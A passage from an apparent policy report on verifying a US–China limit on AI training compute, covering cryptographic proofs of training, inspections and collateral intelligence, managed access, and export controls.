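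Applying the standard to a commercial model is more sensitive, because a competitor would learn a good deal from the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the share of synthetic data. Casper and colleagues recommend itemised reports that would contain all three, though they acknowledge the security risk. But this problem concerns inspections, and the two governments can finish the standard without solving it.

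The negotiators may still reveal a little through the exceptions they fight for. If one delegation insisted on leaving synthetic text out of the count, the other would suspect that the first side's companies relied on it.

The bigger danger is that each side will push for rules that suit its own industry. A country whose companies run many experiments gains if abandoned runs don't count. A country whose companies use other developers' models to train their own gains if the compute spent on those teacher models doesn't count, or if anything free to download is exempt. If Chinese chips were slower than American ones in 8-bit formats, Beijing would have a reason to count operations at every precision equally, and Washington would have a reason to discount 8-bit operations. Either government could also label capabilities research as safety work to keep it out of the count.

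None of this requires a secret flaw, so testing the text for backdoors won't help much. It would be better for each team to calculate, before anyone signs, how every proposed exception would change the compute counted for a set of sample models, including some that resemble the other side's. If an exception cut one country's totals by 40% and the other's by 2%, both would see it. If the teams couldn't agree on an exception, they could count all the computation the chips did and set a higher limit.

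The two governments would also have to agree on when to revise the text. Casper and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds and standards every three or six months. A regulator can do this by itself, but rival states would have to negotiate every revision, and the side that benefits from an outdated rule could refuse to change it. The agreement could instead let technical experts, perhaps within an existing standards body, update the conversion rates for new chips while the two governments kept control of the limit.

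## Cryptographic proofs about training

To apply a counting rule, a verifier needs figures such as the number of parameters and training tokens, but a company may refuse to hand over the records behind them. With cryptography, the company can keep its records and prove mathematically that they lead to the total it declared. Researchers have done this for small models and for parts of larger ones, but nobody has done it for a frontier training run.

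### Commitments

The fingerprints that a network tap records come from a hash function. One such function, the American standard SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows how to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A company can therefore keep its training data secret but publish the hash, which prevents it from substituting other data later. Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment.

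Hashing alone doesn't hide a value that others can guess. If a company published the hash of its model's number of parameters, a rival could hash every plausible number until one matched. The company therefore combines the value x with a long random number r and publishes

c = hash(r, x)

To open the commitment, the company reveals r and x, and anyone can recalculate c.

A company can also open part of a large commitment. It splits its data into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. To show that a block belongs to the data, the company reveals the block and one neighbouring hash at each level, which comes to 30 hashes for a billion blocks.

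### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the company convince the verifier, without opening the commitment, that the hidden values satisfy some equation. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing, and the verifier learns nothing else about the values.

The verifier can check a huge calculation cheaply by testing it at random. Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the prover claims that A × B = C. The verifier picks a random column of numbers r and checks whether

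A × (B × r) = C × r

If any entry of C is wrong, the two sides will differ for almost every choice of r. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, a size used in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the full product takes about 4.4 trillion multiplications and the check takes about 800 million.

Many proof systems for AI apply sumcheck, a more elaborate test on the same principle, to committed values. Roughly, the prover masks its answers with random numbers that cancel out if the equation holds. Some operations are hard to express as addition and multiplication. For these, the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table of correct pairs (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026).

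Applied to one training step, the procedure looks like this:

1. Before training starts, the company commits to its data, its training procedure and the initial weights.
2. It runs a batch of text through the model and measures the error in the predictions.
3. It works backwards through the model to find how a change in each weight would affect the error. These values are the gradients.
4. It adjusts the weights. In the simplest version, the new weights are the old weights minus a small multiple of the gradients.
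5. It commits to the new weights and proves that they follow from the old weights, the data and the procedure.
6. The next step starts from the commitment to the new weights, so the proofs form a chain.

### From training logs to proofs

The first schemes used logs instead of zero-knowledge proofs. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer saves the model's weights at intervals during training and records the data and settings used at each step, and the verifier reruns some of the steps. The researchers tested it on image classifiers with up to about 25 million parameters. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reported that early schemes of this kind could be forged. Proof-of-training-data, from 2023, added a statistical test for language models. For a short time after training on a text, a model predicts that text unusually well, so the verifier can check whether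 the saved weights fit the declared order of the data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that a trainer can add undeclared data and still pass this test.

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defined the stronger goal of proving that a model came from a specified training procedure while hiding both the model and the data. General-purpose proof systems could do this in theory but were far too slow, so researchers began to build specialised ones. *zkDL* (2023) handled a network with 10 million parameters. Kaizen (2024) made each proof also cover the one before, so the verifier needs to check only the last. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reached language models with 13 billion parameters, but only for a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and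 colleagues, 2026) proved a property of the finished model rather than the training itself.

| System | Size of model | What it proves | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | 1,000 parameters | A complete training run | 10 minutes, plus an hour for commitments |
| *zkDL*, 2023 | 10 million | One training step | Under a second |
| Kaizen, 2024 | 10 million | One training step, linked to earlier steps | 15 minutes |
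| *VeriLoRA*, 2025 | 3 to 13 billion | One fine-tuning step for a small add-on | 2 to 4 minutes |
| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | 13 billion | The finished model's error on chosen text | About 2 minutes |

The times come from different hardware and kinds of network, so they show only the general trend. Liang and colleagues also got their figure by adding up the results of tests of separate operations on artificial data. In their scheme, the company commits to its model before the auditor chooses the text, so it can't tune the model to the test. The amount of computation the proof needs doesn't depend on how long the training took, but for the same reason the proof can't show how much compute the company used. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) also avoids proving every step, by showing that the finished model is close to the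 best possible one, so it doesn't help verify a limit on compute either.

Checking any of these proofs is easy. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving a fine-tuning step took 17 to 31 seconds, but a laptop checked the proof in under 8 milliseconds and a combined proof of 10,000 steps in 132 milliseconds. A government could check the proofs on a computer it already trusts, without installing anything in the other country to do so.

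### The gap to a frontier run

In *VeriLoRA*, Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. The training run in the counting example used 25,000 H100s for 42 days. If the same ratio held, proving every step during the run would take 25 million H100s, more than all the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. The ratio would probably be higher for full training, because every weight changes.

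Part of the reason is that AI chips are built for quick, imprecise arithmetic on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while proof systems need exact arithmetic, often on numbers of about 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters used about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. The computation fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handled one layer at a time.

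Proofs of inference have improved much faster. Xia and colleagues list a result from the company Attestable, which proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on a single H100. Training is harder to prove because it adds the backward pass and a long chain of dependent steps, but the inference result suggests that today's slowdown from proving training may not be permanent.

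*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argued that the company should prove only random samples of the run. The company would commit to selected intermediate results at every step, while a network tap hashed the traffic between servers. The verifier would later choose a step and some random entries in its matrices, and the company would rerun the step and prove that those entries were correct. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance that 4,605 samples would miss all of them would be about 1 in 10²⁰. The sampling resembles the recomputation described earlier, but the verifier doesn't need to see the data, so the company doesn't have to let a rival's computers into an isolated room.

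These estimates are for a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Proving one full step by sampling would take 1,024 chips seven hours and cost about $14,000. Checking every multiplication in that step would take roughly 100,000 times as much work, or most of a century on the same chips. A mixture of about 10,600 challenges, nearly all much smaller than a full step, would cost $326,000, or 0.3% of a $100 million training budget. Making the run provable would also use 2% to 10% of the company's training budget.

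A limit on compute would be cheaper to check. Each step's proof would add that step's operations to a running total and show that the total was still under the limit. To understate the total, a company would have to hide a larger model, more text or more steps, all of which leave large discrepancies. For instance, if it trained on twice the declared text, about half of its steps would use data missing from its commitment, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of exposing this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think verifying a compute limit might cost $15,000 to $25,000.

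No one has built the system. The paper allows about 36 months for a proof of concept and lists 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which nobody has yet done in the arithmetic that AI chips use, even for a language model with a million parameters. The design also leaves out sparse models and reinforcement learning, which many frontier models now depend on. Dong says cryptography "can already prove to an outside party that something happened". That is true of a fine-tuning step, but verifying a treaty would require proofs for a much larger training run. Cankaya therefore calls zero-knowledge proofs a "tentative plan B", to use if they mature.

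Liu and Sharma have a working system that covers whole training runs, but it relies on more than cryptography. Their software records a compressed fingerprint of the weights after every update and replays about 1% of the updates. This added at most 19% to the training time of a model with 2 billion parameters. The record is trustworthy only if the trainer can't forge or alter a disguised program running on its own machine. That may be a fair assumption for the academic leaderboard they designed the system for, but a government could assign a team of specialists to reverse-engineer the program.

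### Results that vary between machines

The rounding that complicates exact reruns is also a problem for the random matrix test. The two sides of the equation add numbers in different orders, so their results may differ even if the chip worked correctly.

Most existing systems convert the model to whole numbers before proving anything, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed. This matters little if a customer only wants to know that a chatbot used the right model. But small differences accumulate over a long training run, and the weights in the proof would drift away from the real ones.

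Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would instead prove each rounding operation exactly as the chip does it. The company would have to make its chips add numbers in a fixed order. In their tests, this slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2%, depending on the length of the text. Each type of chip also needs its own description, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips group and round their sums differently. Huawei's chips would presumably need one too.

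A proof could also tolerate small errors. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, design a protocol with two thresholds. If y is the declared result and C(x) the exact one, the verifier always accepts an honest proof when

|y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀

and almost always rejects when the difference is greater than a larger number, Δ. The hard part is that every check has to forgive a small error, and a cheater could use up that allowance at each stage. Their protocol sets the allowances backwards from the last check so that a large error can't shrink out of sight along the way. So far this is a theoretical result for general calculations, without an implementation for AI.

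Hardware faults would cause errors even if the arithmetic were perfectly fixed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one undetected error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At those rates, a run of 10 million chip-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 undetected errors, and a cheater could try to pass off a deliberate change as one of them.

Rerunning the training has the same difficulty but can handle it with less computation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to control the differences that hardware introduces, so that an auditor can repeat the training. By the paper's own comparison, the method is about 220 times more efficient than Kaizen, but the auditor has to see the model and the data.

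### Training that nobody declared

Even if a company proves beyond doubt that a training run took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, below a ceiling of 10²⁵, the proof doesn't show what its chips did the following week or what chips in another building were doing during the run. Baker and colleagues treat checking for undeclared work as a separate task for the verifier, and a better proof system would not remove the need for it.

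The declared run may also depend on undeclared work. A company could train a model in secret, commit to the result as its "initial" weights, and then give a valid proof of a short run that starts from them. The verifier can prevent this by requiring that the initial weights be generated from a random number that both sides helped choose. Distillation is harder to catch, because the commitment fixes the training text but doesn't show whether a powerful undeclared model wrote it.

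The 2026 proposal still needs a network tap because, without one, the company would produce every commitment itself and could invent a consistent record of a training run that never took place. The tap also counts the exchanges between servers, which reveals extra training steps.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* describes a method that would help detect undeclared work at a known data centre. Inference divides naturally into separate compartments but frontier training can't, so a verifier could rule out frontier training by checking that a site's work is divided this way, without learning what the work was. Finding hidden data centres would still depend on satellites, supply-chain records and spies.

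Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that, in a standard theoretical model, no zero-knowledge system can cover every calculation that depends on outside answers, such as human judgements or web pages. Such a system becomes possible if the source signs each answer. In reinforcement learning with human raters, the raters or their employer would have to sign the scores, and the two governments would have to decide whose signatures to accept.

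### Open competitions and separate standards

The United States and China would gain less from a joint laboratory for cryptographic proofs than from one for protective cases or network taps, because researchers already do this work in public. Xia and colleagues, at Shenzhen University, measured six proof systems and published a breakdown of each one's running time. Liang and colleagues, based in China and Singapore, built their prover on code from a Canadian team and reran the system of Garg and colleagues on their own machines. They couldn't rerun Kaizen or two other systems because no public code was available. Open papers are not quite enough, and requiring funded projects to release their code would be an inexpensive improvement.

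Joint development here also carries less risk of teaching a rival to evade verification. Following Kerckhoffs, cryptographers already assume that an attacker knows how the whole system works. A flaw in a proof system is usually in a published argument or program, which engineers can replace without opening any servers.

The choice of the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, shows how a government can come to trust a design it had no part in. In 1997 the US standards agency, NIST, invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a new cipher. It published the 15 accepted candidates, and specialists, including the competing designers, spent two years attacking them. In 2000 NIST chose a cipher designed by two Belgians, and three years later the National Security Agency approved it for top-secret information. American officials could trust the cipher because many capable people with a motive to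 break it had tried and failed.

Rivals have also contributed to this process. In 2004 and 2005, Wang Xiaoyun and other Chinese cryptographers published attacks on MD5 and SHA-1, two American hash functions used worldwide. NIST responded with another open competition, which produced a new standard, SHA-3. But open competitions don't compel states to publish what their agencies find, and Beijing might have had an advantage for years if the Chinese team had kept its attacks secret.

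Openness has not led to a common standard, however. China requires many government and critical systems to use its own cipher (SM4), hash function (SM3, which Wang helped design) and signature scheme (SM2). International standards bodies have accepted both the Chinese and American algorithms, but each government still prefers its own for sensitive work. A Chinese official might therefore object to a treaty that relied on SHA-256, which the National Security Agency designed.

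For commitments, the company could publish both a SHA-256 hash and an SM3 hash of the same data. To cheat, it would need substitute data that matched both. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect checks against the tap's SHA-256 hashes to take up less than 5% of the proving work, so a second hash should add only a few per cent if it takes about as much work to check. They put the cost of proving at a small part of the training budget, and using two complete proof systems would roughly double it.

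Some proof systems need more direct cooperation because they depend on public numbers calculated from a secret, and anyone who keeps the secret can forge proofs. Several parties can produce the numbers together, so that a forger would need every party's share of the secret. If an American team and a Chinese team each contributed a share and then destroyed it, each government would need to trust only its own team. The two countries could avoid the problem by choosing a system based on hashes, which needs no such secret and, according to Xia and colleagues, is likely to withstand quantum computers.

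The best joint project would be an open competition with an agreed target, such as a proof of the backward pass for a million-parameter model in the arithmetic of both an Nvidia and a Huawei chip. The governments would have to agree on the rules, the test model and the judges, but the entrants could work wherever they liked.

### Checking the mathematics by machine

A competition gives people confidence that nobody has found a flaw. For some parts of a proof system, the two governments could ask for stronger evidence, a mathematical proof. Software such as Lean can check one step by step once somebody has written it in a formal language. The core of such a checker is small enough for each government to write its own, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. American officials could accept one from a Chinese laboratory or AI model if it passed on their own machine.

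Few cryptographers used to write formal proofs because doing so took too much work. AI systems can now write them for difficult research mathematics, so a complete machine-checked proof for a treaty's protocol looks feasible. It would establish that a company making a false claim about its training has at most a tiny chance of passing verification. Liang and colleagues, for instance, calculate that their scheme offers about 127 bits of security, or odds of roughly 1 in 10³⁸ that a false claim passes.

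These theorems rest on unproven assumptions, such as the difficulty of finding two files with the same hash. Many systems, including *VeriLoRA*, also let the prover calculate the verifier's random challenges from a hash. The usual security argument treats the hash as perfectly random, which no real hash function is. Proofs in Lean would start from these assumptions, and the AI systems that write the proofs might also help someone find an attack on one of the assumptions. Open competitions would therefore still be necessary.

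A valid proof can also establish the wrong claim. If the formal definition of an operation left out integer arithmetic, as the EU's wording does, a company could train with integers and prove that it had performed almost no operations, and the proof would pass the checker. People from both countries would have to read the definitions and agree that they match the treaty, though the definitions might fill only a few dozen pages even if the proof filled thousands. Engineers would also need to prove that the software follows the protocol.

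American and Chinese experts should write the definitions together. This requires no commercial secrets and no access to each other's chips, and they would discover any disagreement over a definition before either side had relied on it. Each government could then have its own AI systems write the proofs, and check the other's proofs at home.

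## What inspections reveal beyond compliance

Collateral intelligence is anything a verifier learns beyond whether the prover complies. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips, for example, also sees the fences, the cooling plant and the make of the network switches. A cryptographic proof could show that a training run stayed under its limit and reveal nothing else, but nobody can yet produce one for a frontier run. Until somebody can, verification will depend on inspectors, taps and meters, which all pick up collateral intelligence.

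The worry that inspections reveal more than compliance is much older than AI. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a 1951 CIA report on which superpower would gain more from the "collateral" information that disarmament inspectors picked up. The CIA recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, although it saw no other way to be sure of Soviet compliance.

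### Leaks in the laboratory and leaks in use

Engineers developing a tool can learn about the equipment they work on and about each other's methods. Bucknall and colleagues have this concern about mechanisms inside chips. Only the project's staff can learn anything this way, and the two governments can choose what to show them.

Once a tool is in use, it collects information about real sites, models and customers, possibly for years. The prover can't substitute harmless stand-ins for these, because the verifier has to check the real ones.

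Joint development adds only to the first kind of leak. If the United States designed a network tap alone and China accepted it, the tap would reveal at least as much about Chinese data centres as a jointly designed one. It might reveal more, because Chinese engineers on a joint team would have objected to any reading the check didn't need. Fear of collateral intelligence is therefore a reason to keep a rival out of some laboratories, but also a reason to let it help decide what the finished tool records.

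### What a data centre gives away

Most of what an inspector sees in a data centre is hard to hide because it has a legitimate use in checking a limit on training.

| What the verifier observes | How it helps to check a limit | What else it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Sets the most computation the site could perform | How fast the state could train a larger model if it left the agreement |
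| Network layout | Shows whether the chips could work together on one training run | Engineering know-how, and which switches a saboteur should attack |
| Power use over time | Shows how hard the chips worked | When the site is busiest, and how much backup power it needs |
| Locks, guards and cameras | Shows whether somebody could swap equipment between visits | How to break in |
| Location | Lets inspectors come back | Where to aim a missile |

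In 2025 Baker and colleagues treated the last of these as a hypothetical danger. They considered declaring which chips a company owns less sensitive than declaring how it uses them, and pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They thought deterrence and shielding could reduce the risk of an attack.

States already attack each other's data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, also reports attacks in the Gulf. Russia's nuclear weapons did not deter Ukraine, so the Cold War precedent is less reassuring than it looks.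 Attacking a commercial data centre apparently carries much less risk for the attacker than attacking a nuclear base, which could have started a nuclear war.

Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist any scheme that reveals where all their chips are, and note that the information could also help someone plan a cyberattack. They describe special hardware that would let a verifier monitor chips closely without being able to locate them accurately. However, the verifier could not make unannounced visits and would have to trust the hardware much more.

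### From a chip count to a year of training

Suppose an inspector counts 25,000 Nvidia H100s at a site, and a meter shows that they work at 40% of their peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the site's yearly training capacity is

25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations

That would be enough for almost nine runs like the one in the counting example, which took 3.6 × 10²⁵.

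An analyst with only satellite pictures would be much less certain. Suppose the cooling plant suggests a draw of 20 to 30 megawatts, enough for 20,000 to 30,000 H100s. The analyst doesn't know whether the chips are H100s or a newer type that is twice as fast for the same power, or whether they run at 30% or 50% of peak, so the estimate would range from 1.9 × 10²⁶ to 9.5 × 10²⁶ operations a year, a factor of five. One visit and a meter reading would reduce that range to a single figure.

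A military planner could use that figure to work out how quickly the other side could break a ceiling openly. At 10¹⁹ operations a second, this site would reach 10²⁶ in 116 days. The verifier also has a legitimate use for the figure. Harack and colleagues note that in nuclear verification, the "break out time" a state would need to build a weapon affects how often inspectors have to visit. If the site could reach a dangerous total in 116 days, a yearly inspection would be too late. Whether the figure is collateral or essential therefore depends on the agreement.

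### What a training run gives away

Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, companies would declare their model weights, training code, training data and usage data, but through technology meant to keep human inspectors from reading them. Even without opening the files, a verifier could infer a lot from the sensors.

In a simple form of large-scale training, several copies of the model work side by side. After each step, every copy passes on its gradients, one number for each parameter. If a tap showed that each copy sent out 800 gigabytes per step, at two bytes a number, the model would have 400 billion parameters. If the verifier also knew that the run took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, it could use the formula from the counting rules to find the amount of training text:

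(3.6 × 10²⁵) ÷ (6 × 4 × 10¹¹) = 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens

The verifier needed only the total number of operations, but it would also have learned the model's size and how much text the company chose to use. Patterns in the traffic and power use might also show how long each step took, how often the run failed, and how much time the company spent on reinforcement learning.

A tap on inference traffic that copied whole packets would collect customers' conversations. A tap that released only fingerprints would protect the content, but the number of fingerprints per hour would still show how busy the service was, and a competitor could use that to estimate sales. The operator could hide the pattern by adding filler traffic, which would use some network capacity.

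The most damaging leak would be the weights themselves, because an inspector who copied them would have the model. Missile inspections don't carry the same risk, since inspectors can count missiles without acquiring any.

### The tradeoff between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman think leaks like these explain why states so rarely agree to limit arms. In their mathematical model, one state may arm in secret while a rival monitors it. The rival needs a good enough chance of detecting cheating, but monitoring must not reveal so much that the rival would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

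Suppose that in any given period secret arming has a chance λ of succeeding, and monitoring has a chance τ of catching an attempt that fails. Trying costs k. Success is worth G more to the cheater than being caught, and the agreement saves the two sides S in total by sparing them an arms race or a war. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the agreement can deter cheating only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

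The left side is the most the cheater can lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected. The right side is what the cheater expects to gain. The faster a state can arm, the better its rival's chance of detecting it must be. For example, in invented units, let S be 10, G be 30 and k be 1. If secret arming has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the verifier needs at least an 11% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, the verifier needs about a 38% chance.

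This sets a minimum for τ. The security requirement sets a maximum, because closer monitoring usually gives the rival more information it could use in a war. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible. If monitoring revealed nothing of military value, there would be no maximum, and in the model the two sides would always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams, so the inspectors might have helped someone overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies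 could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Limiting aircraft or armies would have required inspections, which Britain refused, partly because they would have revealed its low stocks of war material.

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is their example of a tradeoff that negotiators softened. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty allowed only narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others.

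The cases fit the theory well, although Coe and Vaynman chose them for variety rather than at random. A state may also exaggerate its fear of spying. In the 1980s Soviet leaders concluded that their own armed forces opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

### Whether the tradeoff holds for AI

By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, a limit on AI training needs close monitoring, because the same chips can run a permitted chatbot and, hours later, a forbidden training job, and satellite images can't show which. Aircraft posed a similar problem between the world wars, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers.

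The danger of that monitoring would depend on what else is in the building. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to pose little risk at sites owned by civilian firms with no role in national security. Many commercial data centres fit that description, but a data centre that also serves an intelligence agency does not. Scher and Thiergart therefore encourage companies to build AI data centres separately from ordinary data centres and sensitive military sites. This would help with new construction, but it would do little for buildings that already combine AI with other uses.

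Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover some of it. They still think workable compromises are likely for most of the agreements they examine, with detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons as the main exception. For data centres, those compromises depend on monitoring hardware that is still unfinished.

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows how much a strict limit can expose. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) admit that their proposal "risks leaking sensitive information due to verification", but they accept this because they consider a race to superintelligence far more dangerous. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and nobody could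 keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth, outside a monitored facility. Inspections would therefore cover university clusters and small companies as well as the largest data centres. A ceiling of 10²⁷ operations would let inspectors concentrate on far fewer sites.

Their draft is not unusual in wanting people on site. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare rely on on-site inspectors.

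Inspections could reveal a great deal that satellites and public filings don't. Epoch AI can place only 15% of known AI chips at large sites, and satellites can't show the type of chip, how fully the operator uses it or how the company trains its models. Inspections would add little about the location and approximate size of the largest commercial sites, which are mostly known already. Harack and colleagues say there would be no tradeoff at all if spies had already found everything an inspection might expose.

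The objection also applies unequally to the two countries. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States thought its open society put it at a disadvantage against the more closed Soviet Union, so Washington favoured inspections and Moscow resisted them. American companies already disclose a good deal to investors and planning authorities. If Chinese companies disclose less, the same inspection would reveal more new information about China, and Beijing would have reason to ask for something in return.

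### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host may not refuse. As *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out, no member has ever used this right. To make such a broad right tolerable, the treaty allows managed access, which lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, and ask inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose. It must also try to show by other means that whatever it hides does not violate the treaty.

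A data centre's host might cover the screens and cable labels and let inspectors open only some of the racks. Suppose 8 of 400 racks hold undeclared equipment. Inspectors who could open all 400 would find it if they recognised it. If they could choose only 20, they would have about a 34% chance of opening at least one of the eight, and with 100 the chance would be 90%.

Delay reduces confidence even more. The chemical treaty lets the host wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before admitting them to the area they asked to inspect. Chemical residues may survive that long, but an operator can stop a training run and erase the model in minutes. Managed access therefore works much better for counting chips and checking seals than for finding out what the chips did last week, unless a tap has already saved a record of the traffic.

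Hosts can also escort inspectors everywhere, as they have in nuclear arms control for decades. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspection ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

### Structured transparency

Managed access starts with a visit and hides things from the visitor. Structured transparency starts with a question and arranges the flow of information so that each party learns only the answer it is entitled to. It has five parts, which for a limit on training would work like this:

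1. Input privacy: the verifier never sees the company's logs or weights.
2. Input verification: the verifier can tell that the logs are genuine.
3. Output privacy: nobody can work backwards from the answer to the secrets.
4. Output verification: both sides can confirm that the agreed program produced the answer.
5. Flow governance: neither side can change the question or the rules alone.

The guarantee processor described earlier is one way to do this, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that it could also confirm that a model passed its tests without revealing the exact results. But it would provide no information about data centres that lack the hardware.

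A fixed program provides less confidence than a human inspector because the verifier has to decide in advance what to ask. An inspector may notice an unexplained cable and follow it, but a program won't unless someone designed it to check for cables. AI reviewers might be more flexible. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests having an AI read a company's code and report only findings about compliance, such as that a program contains a new training algorithm. The verifier would have to be sure that the review took place every time and that nobody could trick the AI. A rival would still learn from even that short finding that the company had invented something.

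### Releasing only a verdict

The strictest form of structured transparency analyses the data on site and releases only "pass" or "fail", as the information barriers for warheads do. Baker and colleagues would use a small cluster in a setup similar to the isolated room in Cankaya's design. The verifier supplies the computers, and the prover controls the room around them, blocks radio signals, searches people on the way out and limits how much data can leave. If the prover already knows what the answer should be, it can also check that the outgoing message contains only that answer.

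A single verdict reveals very little, but a verifier who can choose the questions could learn a lot by asking many. It might ask whether a model has more than 500 billion parameters, then, if the answer is no, whether it has more than 250 billion, halving the range each time. Twenty answers would narrow a range of a trillion parameters to about a million. The parties therefore need to fix the questions and limit how often the verifier can ask them.

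False alarms would cause further leaks. If 1% of checks on compliant states failed and the verifier ran 1,000 such checks a year, it would have ten false alarms to investigate. Each investigation would reveal more than the pass-or-fail result did, so a tool with many false alarms would gradually expose the secrets it was meant to protect. Rigorous testing before installation would protect those secrets as well as catch cheaters.

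### Dummy sites and older chips

The two countries could do much of that testing at a dummy facility, a small data centre built for the purpose, with no customers, no military neighbours and no valuable models. They could fill it with chips that both sides have already owned and examined for years. American and Chinese engineers could then open every rack, record all the traffic and practise inspections on each other. Both teams would still learn the tool's flaws, but the site's location, layout and security would be of no use to an attacker.

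However, success there may not carry over to a real site. If the teams staged 300 varied violations and the tool caught them all, they could be about 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of similar violations on that equipment. They would know much less about how it would perform with 100,000 newer chips, faster links and thousands of customers. Power monitoring is especially likely to perform worse, because Kimpson's method needs reference recordings from the monitored chip.

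Each government could repeat the final tests at home on its newest hardware and share only the rates of missed violations and false alarms. The Americans would then have to rely on a Chinese report about Chinese chips, and the Chinese on an American one. To limit this reliance, the dummy site should use the newest equipment that both governments are willing to let each other examine.

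## Export controls and joint work on chips

American law would limit what the two countries could put in such a site. Anyone who sends an advanced AI chip to China needs a licence, and so does anyone who shares certain unpublished knowledge about how to design or make one, even if they ship nothing. These rules are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces.

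### What counts as an export

The regulations cover technology as well as goods, including the information needed to develop, make, use or repair a product. Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* explains that an American can release technology by discussing it with a foreign person or by letting that person inspect equipment that reveals it. A release inside the United States also counts, and lawyers call it a deemed export. If an Nvidia engineer in California told a visiting Chinese colleague about an unpublished method that a chip uses to protect its private key, the engineer might have exported that method to China.

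Some rules depend on who receives the help. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help Chinese factories that make advanced chips, even if everything they supply comes from other countries. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations it considers a security risk. According to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Revises Export Rules on Entity List Companies*, a listed organisation generally can't receive even low-level American technology without a licence. Huawei has been on the list since May 2019. In March 2025, BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which helped convene the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing. China's nuclear weapons laboratory joined the list in 1997, the year its joint projects with American laboratories began, so a listing doesn't rule out cooperation that Washington wants.

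Encryption has separate rules, but they restrict verification tools less than they appear to. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* say that published information needs no licence, except for encryption software. But the encryption controls mainly cover keeping data confidential. They exclude functions that only sign data or show that nobody has altered it, and those functions make up most of what attestation and a network tap's fingerprints do. Publicly downloadable source code that uses published cryptographic methods is generally exempt from the controls too.

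### What the exclusions leave free

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology from the export regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", such as in a library, at an open conference or on a public website.

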